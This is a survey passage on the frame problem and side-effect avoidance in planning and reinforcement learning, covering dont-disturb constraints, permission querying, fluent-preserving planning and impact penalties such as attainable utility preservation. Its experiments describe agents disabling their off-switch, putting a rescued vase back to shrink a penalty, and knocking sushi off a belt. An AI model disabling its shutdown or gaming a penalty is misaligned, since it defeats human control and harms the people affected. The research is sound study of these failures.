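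Murray Shanahan, who wrote the frame-problem entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that logic can express this concisely. One line covers all the particles:

```
fridgeon(x, s)  ↔  particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)
```

With this definition, only the fridge needs a successor-state axiom, which fully solves the narrow problem. But Shanahan accepts that Fodor's metaphysical point still holds. Whether most things stay the same depends on which properties we count, and although we would all leave out fridgeons, it is hard to say what principle excludes them.

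Gryz objects that Fodor did not need a strange property. A particle's location is a natural property, and it changes even more often than the particle's status as a fridgeon. We ignore both because neither matters to everyday action, so Gryz thinks Fodor's puzzle is again about relevance. This makes the problem worse for someone who wants to limit a robot's effects, because just crossing the kitchen moves an enormous number of air molecules.

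The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about induction in 1954. Call an object *grue* if it is green and the time is before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and the time is midnight or later. Call it *bleen* if it is blue before midnight or green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was both green and grue. If we project "green" into the future, we expect green emeralds tomorrow, and if we project "grue", we expect blue ones.

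The law of inertia has the same problem. A green box on a kitchen shelf will be green tomorrow if *green* persists by default, but blue if *grue* does. The choice affects requirements as well as predictions. If the owner tells a robot to keep every fluent of the box unchanged, and the robot's fluents are *grue* and *bleen*, the robot must paint the box blue at midnight.

Dismissing *grue* as artificial because its definition mentions midnight begs the question, as White explains in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs*. If we start with *grue* and *bleen*, we have to define *green* as "grue before midnight, bleen afterwards", so the definition of *green* mentions midnight instead. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so we cannot choose between them on logical grounds. The choice has to reflect how the world works causally.

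White also reports that, in propositional logic, a designer who picks suitable primitive fluents can make circumscription produce any outcome consistent with the axioms and the stated effects of the actions. The choice of vocabulary can affect the result even with a simpler method, counting changes. In the Yale shooting example, suppose someone has just loaded the gun with several cartridges, so that it is still loaded after a shot. Let *match* be true when *alive* and *loaded* are both true or both false. Any two of these three fluents determine the third, so any two are enough to describe the situation.

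| Fluents in the vocabulary | Changes if Fred dies | Changes if the gun comes unloaded and Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| *alive*, *loaded* | 1 | 1 |
| *loaded*, *match* | 1 | 2 |
| *alive*, *match* | 2 | 1 |

Anyone who believes the history with the fewest changes will conclude that Fred dies if they describe the situation using *loaded* and *match*, but that he survives if they use *alive* and *match*.

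### Ten changes at most

Suppose an owner lets a robot change at most ten fluents. If the model of the kitchen has one fluent for whether the fridge is on, switching the fridge off changes one fluent. If the model also has a fridgeon fluent for each of *N* particles, the same action changes *N* + 1 fluents, which exceeds the limit whenever *N* is ten or more.

Side-effect counts can differ just as much between ordinary descriptions. Tearing the page out of the telephone book had 302 side effects because the model had a separate fluent for each of the three hundred subscribers. Another designer might use a single fluent for whether the page is in the book, and would then count three side effects: the page is gone from the book, *p* has it, and *p* knows the number. A limit of ten side effects forbids *p* to tear out the page under the first model and allows it under the second, though both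 are sensible ways to describe a telephone book.

A limit on the number of changes an action may make, whatever the number, has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the vocabulary. With *m* true-or-false fluents there are 2^*m* possible states, and we can label each state with a different row of *m* trues and falses. The usual fluents give one such labelling, but any other will do, with each position in the row serving as a new fluent. Let *S* be the state before an action and *T* a different state after it. If we label *S* with all falses and *T* with one true and the rest false, the action makes one change. If we instead label *T* with all trues, the action makes *m* changes. Both vocabularies have *m* fluents and can express the same facts.

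The designer might try to count only primitive fluents. This would exclude fridgeons, because we define them in terms of the fridge. But we could instead treat one particle's being a fridgeon as primitive and define the fridge's being on in terms of that. Causation gives a reason to prefer the fridge, since the switch acts on its motor. But if the designer also excluded everything that depends causally on the fridge, he would exclude the milk, which goes sour when the fridge is off. He has to distinguish what changes only by definition from what the fridge does to other things. Drawing that distinction is reasonable, and it is part of choosing a vocabulary.

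### Weighting the fluents

Another idea is to give each fluent a weight and limit the total weight of the changes:

```
cost(S, T) = sum of w(f) over every fluent f that differs between S and T
```

The designer can easily deal with fridgeons by giving them a weight of zero, so that switching off the fridge carries the same penalty as before. He could also give each telephone entry a weight of 1/300, so that losing all of them carries the same penalty as losing one page. But it's not obvious that a page should have the same weight as any other fluent, or that every entry on it should count equally, since one may be for the only doctor in town. The right weights depend on what the library's readers need, and the designer has to find that out from them.

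Weights chosen for one vocabulary may also have no equivalent in another. Suppose the designer uses *alive* and *loaded*, and gives Fred's life a weight of 10 and the state of the gun a weight of 1. Starting with Fred alive and the gun loaded, the penalty is 1 for unloading the gun, 10 for killing Fred, and 11 for doing both. Now suppose the designer switches to *alive* and *match* and wants to keep the same penalties. Unloading the gun changes only *match*, so *match* needs a weight of 1. Killing Fred changes both fluents, so *alive* needs a weight of 9. But if Fred is dead and the gun is unloaded, *match* is true again and only *alive* has changed, so the penalty is 9 instead of 11. A robot that had shot Fred could reduce its penalty by unloading the gun afterwards. No other weights would fix this, because the first two penalties already determine both weights.

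Nor do weights help with anything that has no fluent, such as the scratches on the floor.

So weighting moves the difficulty into the choice of weights, where the designer must at least say what he thinks matters. If he gives zero weight to everything the robot may change and a prohibitive weight to everything else, he gets a frame condition, which still depends on the vocabulary. If the model includes fridgeons and the scope of change contains only whether the fridge is on, the robot can never switch it off, so the scope must also include everything that changes by definition when the fridge does. A requirement that the milk stay fresh avoids this problem, because adding a fluent for every particle in the kitchen leaves it just as strict, provided the model has a fluent for the milk.

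## Planners told what to leave alone

A STRIPS planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal, so it may change anything the goal leaves out. A requirement that the milk stay fresh, for example, has no effect unless the planner checks its plans against that requirement. A designer can list what the planner must protect, list what it may change and have it ask before changing anything else, or tell it to change as little as possible.

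In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) named what the planner must protect. Their title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni had more ordinary harms in mind. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", a program that operates a computer on someone's behalf, is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

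An agent given constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches its goal without breaking any of them. If it were instead given a utility function, which scores how good each state of the world is, it would have to look for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan.

### Protecting files

For the softbot, the constraint is:

```
dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

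For every *f*, either *f* is on tape or it still exists as a file. To define when a plan satisfies such a constraint, let *W0* describe the world at the start and *Wj* the world after the plan's *j*th action. Let *Cθ* be the constraint's formula *C* with particular objects in place of its variables. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if, for every *j* and every *θ*,

```
if W0 ⊨ Cθ then Wj ⊨ Cθ
```

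where ⊨ means "implies". So any instance of *C* that was true at the start must be true after every action.

Because the definition refers back to the initial state, the agent does not have to repair what was already wrong. If the constraint protects the privacy of a user's files and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. Similarly, if a robot found both of the suitcase's latches up, a *dont-disturb* constraint against that state would give it no reason to lower one. These constraints also cannot conflict with each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

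To forbid any change to *P*, in either direction, a designer can use two constraints, *dont-disturb(P(x))* and *dont-disturb(¬P(x))*. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the single constraint *dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))* would do this, but under their own definition it forbids nothing, because no starting state makes a contradiction true. Writing a pair of constraints for every fluent outside the scope of change gives the designer a frame condition that applies at every step of the plan.

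### Checking an action's effects

The planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before adding one, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. If an effect makes *P* false and the constraint protects *P ∨ Q*, the constraint breaks when *Q* is false as well:

```
violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q
```

Suppose the softbot considers deleting *paper.tex*. The effect is *¬isa(paper.tex, file)*, so the violation condition is *¬written-to-tape(paper.tex)*, meaning that the deletion breaks the constraint if the paper is not on tape. The planner can then respond in four ways.

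- *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. This lets the softbot delete a temporary file that it created itself.
- *Confront* it, if the effect happens only under some condition, by making that condition false beforehand. A command that empties a directory deletes the paper only if the paper is in that directory, so the softbot can move the paper out first.
- *Evade* it, by making sure that the violation condition is false after the action. Here the softbot copies the paper to tape.
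- *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to free some space.

The paper existed at the start, and the deletion is unconditional, so only the last two responses are available. If the softbot has no tape drive and nothing else to delete, it has to decline the order, because *dont-disturb* takes priority over the goal.

Each check is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search may still take much longer, because ruling out the obvious plan can make the planner search much further for another, or search forever.

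The constraint protects only what its wording covers. If the softbot can replace *paper.tex* with an empty file of the same name, it can free the space while the file still exists. A tape copy from last year would also satisfy the constraint, even if the author has rewritten the paper since.

The check also needs a complete list of effects. Weld and Etzioni excluded laws that connect fluents, so the designer has to list every indirect effect under the action that produces it. If the designer does this for the suitcase and a constraint requires the suitcase to stay shut, the planner can prevent it from opening by lowering latch 1 first, unless another constraint protects latch 1.

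The later *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter rule. The designer writes a formula that must be false throughout the plan. The rule makes no comparison with the starting state, so if the formula is already true there, no plan is acceptable. During search, the planner learns which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition and can turn back before reaching it.

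### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are acceptable as long as the agent reverses them. To search old mail, a softbot may have to uncompress the files, but it should compress them again when it has finished. For this, Weld and Etzioni defined *restore(C)*, which looks only at *Wn*, the world at the end of the plan. If *G* is the goal, the condition is:

```
if W0 ⊨ Cθ then ( Wn ⊨ Cθ  or  G ⊨ ¬Cθ )
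```

The second alternative applies when a user asks for an uncompressed file. A robot that drops a vase and glues it back together satisfies *restore(¬broken(vase))* but violates *dont-disturb(¬broken(vase))*.

The planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every *dont-disturb* constraint. It then goes through the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal for each mess they make. It has to check the clean-up actions too, because wiping crumbs off a counter can put them on the floor. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it and goes on to the next, since the user's orders take priority over tidiness.

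This can leave a mess that the planner could have avoided. Suppose two actions would both achieve the goal safely, but one makes a mess that nothing can clean up. If the planner happens to choose that one, it does not go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this problem but had not seen it happen in the cases they examined. They thought most actions in software and kitchens are easy to undo.

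Eggs are an exception because the agent can't restore them after making an omelette. For such resources they suggested a third constraint, *min-consume*, but finding the plan that uses the fewest eggs may require examining every plan, which they had set out to avoid. They also considered having the agent clean up after other people, but expected users to find this extremely annoying because the agent might start tidying while someone was still working.

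### Asking about the carpet

With *dont-disturb*, the agent may change anything the designer forgot to protect. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) reverses this default. Its agent describes the world by *features*, which are fluents that can have more than two values, such as the position of a box. Some features are known to be *free* to change, and others are known to be *locked*. The rest are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise, so its scope of change contains only the free features.

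The agent plans in a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each possible result of an action and the reward for taking it. A *policy* says what to do in each state. Let *r(s, a)* be the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *x(s, a)* the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later times counting for less if the designer chooses. The agent solves:

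```
maximise    the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all s and a
subject to  x(s, a) = 0 wherever a locked or unknown feature
            differs in s from its initial value
```

Further constraints make the values of *x* consistent with the model's probabilities. The result is the best policy that never enters a forbidden state, even temporarily. But a state is forbidden no matter what caused the change, so if the model includes some chance that a cat will knock over a locked vase whatever the robot does, no policy is acceptable.

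In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through an open door and then a closed one, *d2*. On the way, the robot can push aside box *b1* or box *b2*, or walk around both, which takes longest. The user might object to a dirty carpet, an open door, or the robot moving a box of fragile things, so every route needs a permission that the robot doesn't have.

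The building also contains a third box and a third door. No best route would change either of them, whatever the user allowed, so the robot does not need to ask about them. That leaves four relevant features, which can be locked or unlocked in 16 combinations. The robot finds the relevant features by planning for only 5 of these combinations, because it can infer the results for the other 11.

Even four questions may be too many, so the robot picks a few features to ask about in a single query. Suppose it can ask about only one feature and already has a permitted route that takes 20 steps. The carpet route takes 5 steps, the route that opens *d2* and moves *b1* takes 8, and the route that only opens *d2* takes 12.

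If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and *d2* is free. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of the 12 it would have taken after asking about *d2*, so it loses 8 steps. If it asks about *d2*, the worst case is that *d2* is locked and the carpet is free, and it loses 15 steps. Permission to move *b1* is useless unless *d2* is also free, so asking about *b1* can also lose 15 steps. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. If it can ask about two features, it should choose the carpet and *d2*, where the worst loss is 4 steps. The rule of picking the query with the smallest worst-case loss is called *minimax regret*.

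Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a simulated six-by-six grid, with ten carpets in random places and a permitted route along the edge. It found the same queries as an exhaustive search in less time. A simpler method that adds features greedily often did as well when the query was small, but fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. The trials measured worst-case loss and did not test whether people would find the questions sensible.

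Asking a poor question makes the robot slower but no less safe, because it still treats every feature it has not cleared as locked. If it has no permitted policy at first, it needs a different way to choose questions. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, presents an algorithm for that case. It tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

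Zhang and colleagues also allowed for *revertible* features, which the agent may change if it changes them back by the end, as with *restore*. When doors could be revertible, their method selected a question about the carpet rather than one about whether *d2* could stay open, because permission to leave the door open would save only the one step of closing it.

"Unknown" here refers only to permission. The robot's model includes the carpet and how it gets dirty, but not whether the user would mind a dirty carpet. A scratch that no feature represents is neither locked nor unknown, so the robot will never ask about it.

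### Turning side effects into costs

If there is nobody to ask, the agent can try to leave the world as close as possible to how it found it. Klassen and McIlraith developed this approach for STRIPS in 2021, and they and their colleagues published a fuller version in 2022, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. That paper defines a *fluent side effect* as a change that remains at the end of the plan and is not part of the goal. A *fluent-preserving* plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible.

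They did not need a new planner to find one. Existing planners can already find the cheapest plan when actions have costs, so Klassen and colleagues translated the problem into one of that kind. All the ordinary actions are free. Once the goal is true, the planner can perform a special action, *end*, and after that no ordinary action is possible. For each fluent *f* that the goal doesn't mention, the planner must then perform one of two bookkeeping actions:

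```
tick(f)     possible only if f has its initial value     cost 0
cross(f)    possible only if f has changed               cost 1
```

Either action makes *noted(f)* true, and the new goal requires *noted(f)* for every such fluent. The planner cannot tick a fluent that has changed, so the total cost equals the number of fluent side effects. In the telephone example, tearing out the page has a total cost of 302, compared with 1 for looking up the number.

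Because ordinary actions carry no penalty, the planner prefers a thousand-step plan to a three-step one if the longer plan preserves one more fluent. It also never refuses a task. If the only way to free disk space is to delete files, a fluent-preserving softbot deletes as few as it can, which probably means the largest ones.

Klassen and McIlraith discussed *necessary* side effects, which every plan for the goal brings about. Planning programs can already find facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. If one of these facts is unacceptable, the agent could decide not to pursue the goal.

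The count also leaves out temporary changes. If someone leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning, the door counts as unchanged. Klassen and McIlraith suggested adding up the differences from the starting state after every step, but left the computation for later work.

### The beaver and the raccoon

Whether a change is bad often depends on who else is affected. A robot that finishes its job still holding the screwdriver may cause itself no problem but inconvenience the next person who needs it. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents may not be able to. Klassen and colleagues therefore defined two further kinds of side effect. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan but not afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the agent can no longer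 reach the goal by following the policy that would have worked before.

The designer lists goals that other agents might have and gives each a weight, which can be the probability that the goal comes up next or the importance of keeping it possible. A *goal-preserving* plan minimises the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable, and a *policy-preserving* plan does the same for policies.

The main example is a robot truck that must drive to a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three cells, but it would have to clean four to save all three goals.

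With three cells, the truck can keep the beaver's routes to the tree and the wood open, or it can let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain. Both plans lose one goal, but the second also makes the raccoon take a different path from the one it would have followed, so it has two policy side effects while the first has one. An animal that doesn't know the truck has been there may be better off under the first plan.

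To find a goal-preserving plan, the planner records the state once the truck has reached the factory. It then tries to plan for each animal in turn, starting from that state each time. It therefore has to solve the other agents' problems as well as the truck's.

Klassen and colleagues compared these methods with standard planning, which ignores side effects, on ten basic problems with all weights set to 1. Each cell below lists the methods' numbers in the order shown in its column heading.

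| Problem | Fluent side effects: standard, fluent-preserving | Goal side effects: standard, fluent-preserving, goal-preserving | Policy side effects: standard, fluent-preserving, policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| zeno-a | 7, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 3 |
| zeno-b | 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| zeno-c | 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| floortile-a | 6, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
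| floortile-b | 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| floortile-c | 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 1 |
| storage-a | 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| storage-b | 8, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| storage-c | 14, 10 | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |

In the wildlife domain, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17, but the animals still could not achieve any of their three goals, because keeping a cell clean counts the same whether or not an animal needs to cross it.

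On floortile-a, fluent side effects fell from 6 to 2 while lost goals rose from 0 to 1. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the floortile robots paint patterns on a floor and cannot stand on painted tiles. A painted tile in the only passage can therefore do far more harm than one in a corner, but a count of fluents does not distinguish them.

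Counting fluents did help elsewhere, removing the lost goal on floortile-c and both lost goals on storage-c. But standard planning blocked no goals in seven of the ten problems, so there was little room for improvement. Klassen and colleagues warned that the benefit of fluent-preserving plans might be anecdotal. The results do show that a plan can change fewer things and still leave other agents worse off.

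Standard planning needed half a second at most, and each of the other methods took at least ten times as long. To test the effect of irrelevant objects, Klassen and colleagues added two duplicates of every object in storage-c except the agents. The fluent-preserving plan had the same number of side effects, but the time to translate the problem rose from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds, and planning time rose from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds. Standard planning still took 0.4 seconds. The program lists every possible action on every object before it starts, so like Dennett's R2D1 it spends time on things that don't matter, though a better translation might avoid some of that work.

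The method considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan, so it may preserve their next goal and ruin the one after that. It also assumes that other agents wait until the acting agent has finished. To protect the goals on the list, a robot might do more damage to goals that nobody listed. Klassen and colleagues added that someone could reverse the method to restrict other agents.

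It also needs a model that can represent the damage. Designers usually write planning models by hand for one task, and include no fluent for a broken vase unless the task involves vases. Klassen and colleagues thought this might be why researchers in classical planning had paid so little attention to side effects. They expected the problem to become more pressing with general-purpose models, perhaps learned from data, that describe more of what actions do.

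### Minimising in belief and in action

Klassen and McIlraith compared their work with the frame problem. In both cases, people leave most things unstated, and a program has to fill them in sensibly. The usual solutions to the frame problem do this by minimising change, and their planner does too. They described avoiding side effects as part of an "objective interpretation problem", which is working out what someone who states a goal really wants.

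Circumscription and fluent-preserving planning are similar in form, and both depend on the designer's vocabulary. In circumscription, the designer chooses what to minimise and what may vary. In fluent-preserving planning, the designer chooses the fluents, and those in the goal may change without penalty. The methods differ in what they minimise, which is the change a reasoner believes has occurred in circumscription and the change an agent causes in planning.

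In Kautz's version of the Yale shooting example, a shot also empties the gun. Suppose the gun is loaded and pointing at Fred, and a robot's goal is to have pulled the trigger. If the robot fires the loaded gun, two fluents change: Fred is no longer alive and the gun is no longer loaded. If it unloads the gun before pulling the trigger, only the second fluent changes, so this is the fluent-preserving plan.

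The same count gave the wrong prediction about waiting and then shooting, because waiting doesn't unload a gun. The robot can unload the gun, though, so unloading it is a good plan.

A robot that minimised change both in its predictions and in its choice of actions would be dangerous. If it considered waiting and then pulling the trigger, it would predict that the gun would become unloaded by itself, since that history has the fewest changes. It would count one side effect, the same number as if it unloaded the gun by hand, so it would have no reason to do so. Minimising side effects is useful only if the robot predicts them with a sounder method, such as successor-state axioms.

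Ties also matter more in planning than in reasoning. In the original version of the example, a shot doesn't empty the gun, so killing Fred and unloading the gun each change one fluent. A reasoner can leave open whether Fred survives, but a planner with two minimal plans has to carry out one of them, and counting changes doesn't rule out shooting Fred. A goal-preserving planner would unload the gun, provided that someone had included one of Fred's goals among those it must preserve.

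A robot also cannot take back a shot the way a reasoner can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The two defaults need different justifications. Assuming that things stay the same is reasonable if most things do so when left alone, while keeping them the same is reasonable if the people concerned are mostly content with how things are. A robot told to make a derelict house fit to live in can correctly assume that most of what is in the house will stay where it is if nobody touches it, but the owner wants hardly any of it left there.

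## Penalties for side effects in reinforcement learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the way. The robot learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer those that bring the most reward. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because that is the quickest route. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but would have to do the same for a shorted electrical socket, a damaged wall and everything else the robot might harm, and is unlikely to think of it all.

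Amodei and colleagues added in a footnote that this seems related to the frame problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made the stronger claim, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, that avoiding side effects poses a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalise all the bad ones explicitly. They instead penalised change in general, so that the designer only has to say what he wants done.

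### Measuring a change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote such penalties in a common form. At each step, the agent receives

```
r(s, a) − β · d(s_new ; s_base)
```

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s_new* is the state after the action, *s_base* is the baseline state, and *d* measures how far *s_new* is from *s_base*. The designer sets *β* so that the agent has an incentive to walk around a vase but also to break eggs for an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette no matter how much the user wanted it.

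Let the baseline be the starting state for now. The simplest choice of *d* counts the features that differ from the baseline, much as a fluent-preserving planner does. This count gives the same penalty for pushing a crate one square along a wall as for pushing it into a corner, even though the robot can undo only the first push.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked at which states the agent can still reach. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, the reachability *R(x; y)* is *γ^N*, where *γ* is a number no greater than 1. If there is no route, it is 0. One possible penalty is 1 − *R(s_new; s_base)*, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But after the robot has broken one vase it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking another 99 costs nothing more. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every state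 *y* in the set of states *S*:

```
d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) · sum over y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )
```

Suppose a world varies only in whether each of three vases is broken, and *γ* is 1. There are eight states, and the robot can reach all of them from the start. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 after two vases and 0.875 after three. Relabeling the states with different fluents can alter a count of changes, but not these penalties.

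The penalty now grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room of a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, which would help. They also acknowledged that computing reachability between every pair of states is impractical in anything larger than a small grid.

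Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the agent has several auxiliary reward functions as well as the one for its task. Let *Q_i(s, a)* be the most reward it could expect under the *i*th auxiliary function if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that reward, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

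```
Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |
Scale(s)      = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a)   = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)
```

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: displaying flowers in the vase, keeping the floor dry and standing by the door. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 8, 6 and 10 on them. If it knocks over the vase, it could earn 0, 3 and 10. The penalty is 8 + 3 = 11, or about 0.46 after dividing by the scale of 24. Walking around the vase might reduce only the last figure, from 10 to 9.8, for a scaled penalty of less than 0.01. With *λ* at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot would knock over the vase only if doing so earned about 0.3 more task reward than walking around it.

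The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, to deter the agent from disabling its off-switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch makes nearly every auxiliary goal easier to achieve, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making improvements that people want.

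The auxiliary goals don't have to include anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in one gridworld to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Their explanation was that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, probably including the one the designer forgot to state.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

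The distance and reachability penalties above took the starting state as their baseline, while attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that step. A designer can combine any of these measures with any of three baselines:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then.
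- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties in a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries objects one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it disturbs the dish.

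With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish, so the meal counts as damage and the agent prevents it. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist changes made by nature and by people.

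In the other version, the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off. In the inaction baseline, the vase breaks, so after the rescue the world keeps differing from the baseline. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase safe, the penalty totals 15. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, the penalty totals about 3, and the agent keeps the 50 it has already earned. In the experiment, every inaction penalty that counted gains as well as losses led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back.

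The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. The agent receives a penalty for lifting the vase only once, at the step when it earns the reward, and no penalty for doing nothing afterward. Putting the vase back must also carry a penalty, even though the vase is still whole at that point. The method therefore makes two predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing more, one from the state after the action and one from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first prediction and survives in the second, and the agent receives a penalty for the difference.

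Turner and colleagues made similar comparisons in 2019 using attainable utility preservation. In one test the agent could block a pallet moving towards a person, in another it rescued a vase, and in a third it could disable its own off-switch.

| Baseline | Leaves the pallet alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | no |
| Starting state | no | yes | no |
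| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

The agent without a penalty passed the first two tests, so the penalties caused those two faults. The stepwise agent also needed to look ahead. A version that compared only the immediate results of acting and not acting disabled the switch, because the shutdown was still a step away.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for some tasks. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with that baseline. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop. A designer could make "keep following the road" the baseline for a car, but would need a different baseline for each kind of task.

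Both inaction baselines also depend on predicting what happens when the agent waits, which was the difficulty in the loaded gun example. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of the belt. An agent whose model left out the drop at the end would predict that the vase survives either way, so it would expect no harm from putting it back.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have a few dozen states and one thing the agent can damage. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell comes alive, dies or stays as it is depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. In three tasks it earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing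 red cells.

The worlds also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. To score side effects, Turner and colleagues measured how much the green cells' final positions differed from what they would have been without the agent. An agent that disturbed no patterns scored zero, and each disturbed pattern added about 4 to the score.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward, because random goals like those of 2019 would have taken far too long to learn in worlds this large. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward and, in most tasks, 3.9 million learning its real task with the penalty. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with one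 penalised for distance from the starting state. They usually ran each method five times on each of four sets of eight worlds.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty | Distance penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Grow grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
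| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Grow grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The distance penalty prevented more damage in two of the tasks. In the first three tasks, only the agent changed anything, so it had disturbed every green cell that differed from its starting state. In the last task, yellow cells appeared by themselves, so the penalty also covered changes that the agent had not caused. This is probably why the agent wandered erratically and earned no reward.

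Attainable utility preservation reduced the damage in all four tasks, though Turner and colleagues had not chosen its auxiliary reward with green cells in mind. This was an advance on the gridworlds. But in the task with the red cells, the damage fell by only a quarter, and Turner and colleagues ran these comparisons in the worlds where the agents had trained. They also could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked well while four or eight did worse, the opposite of what they had found in 2019. As they increased *λ*, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

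### Work since 2025

An agent that does nothing causes no damage but is useless. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap" and reports that, in one test, agents trained on a penalty alone, with no outcome reward, ended with no task success in any run. The same thing happened in the 2019 gridworlds whenever *λ* was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary reward unattainable, so the full reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*, which was negative.

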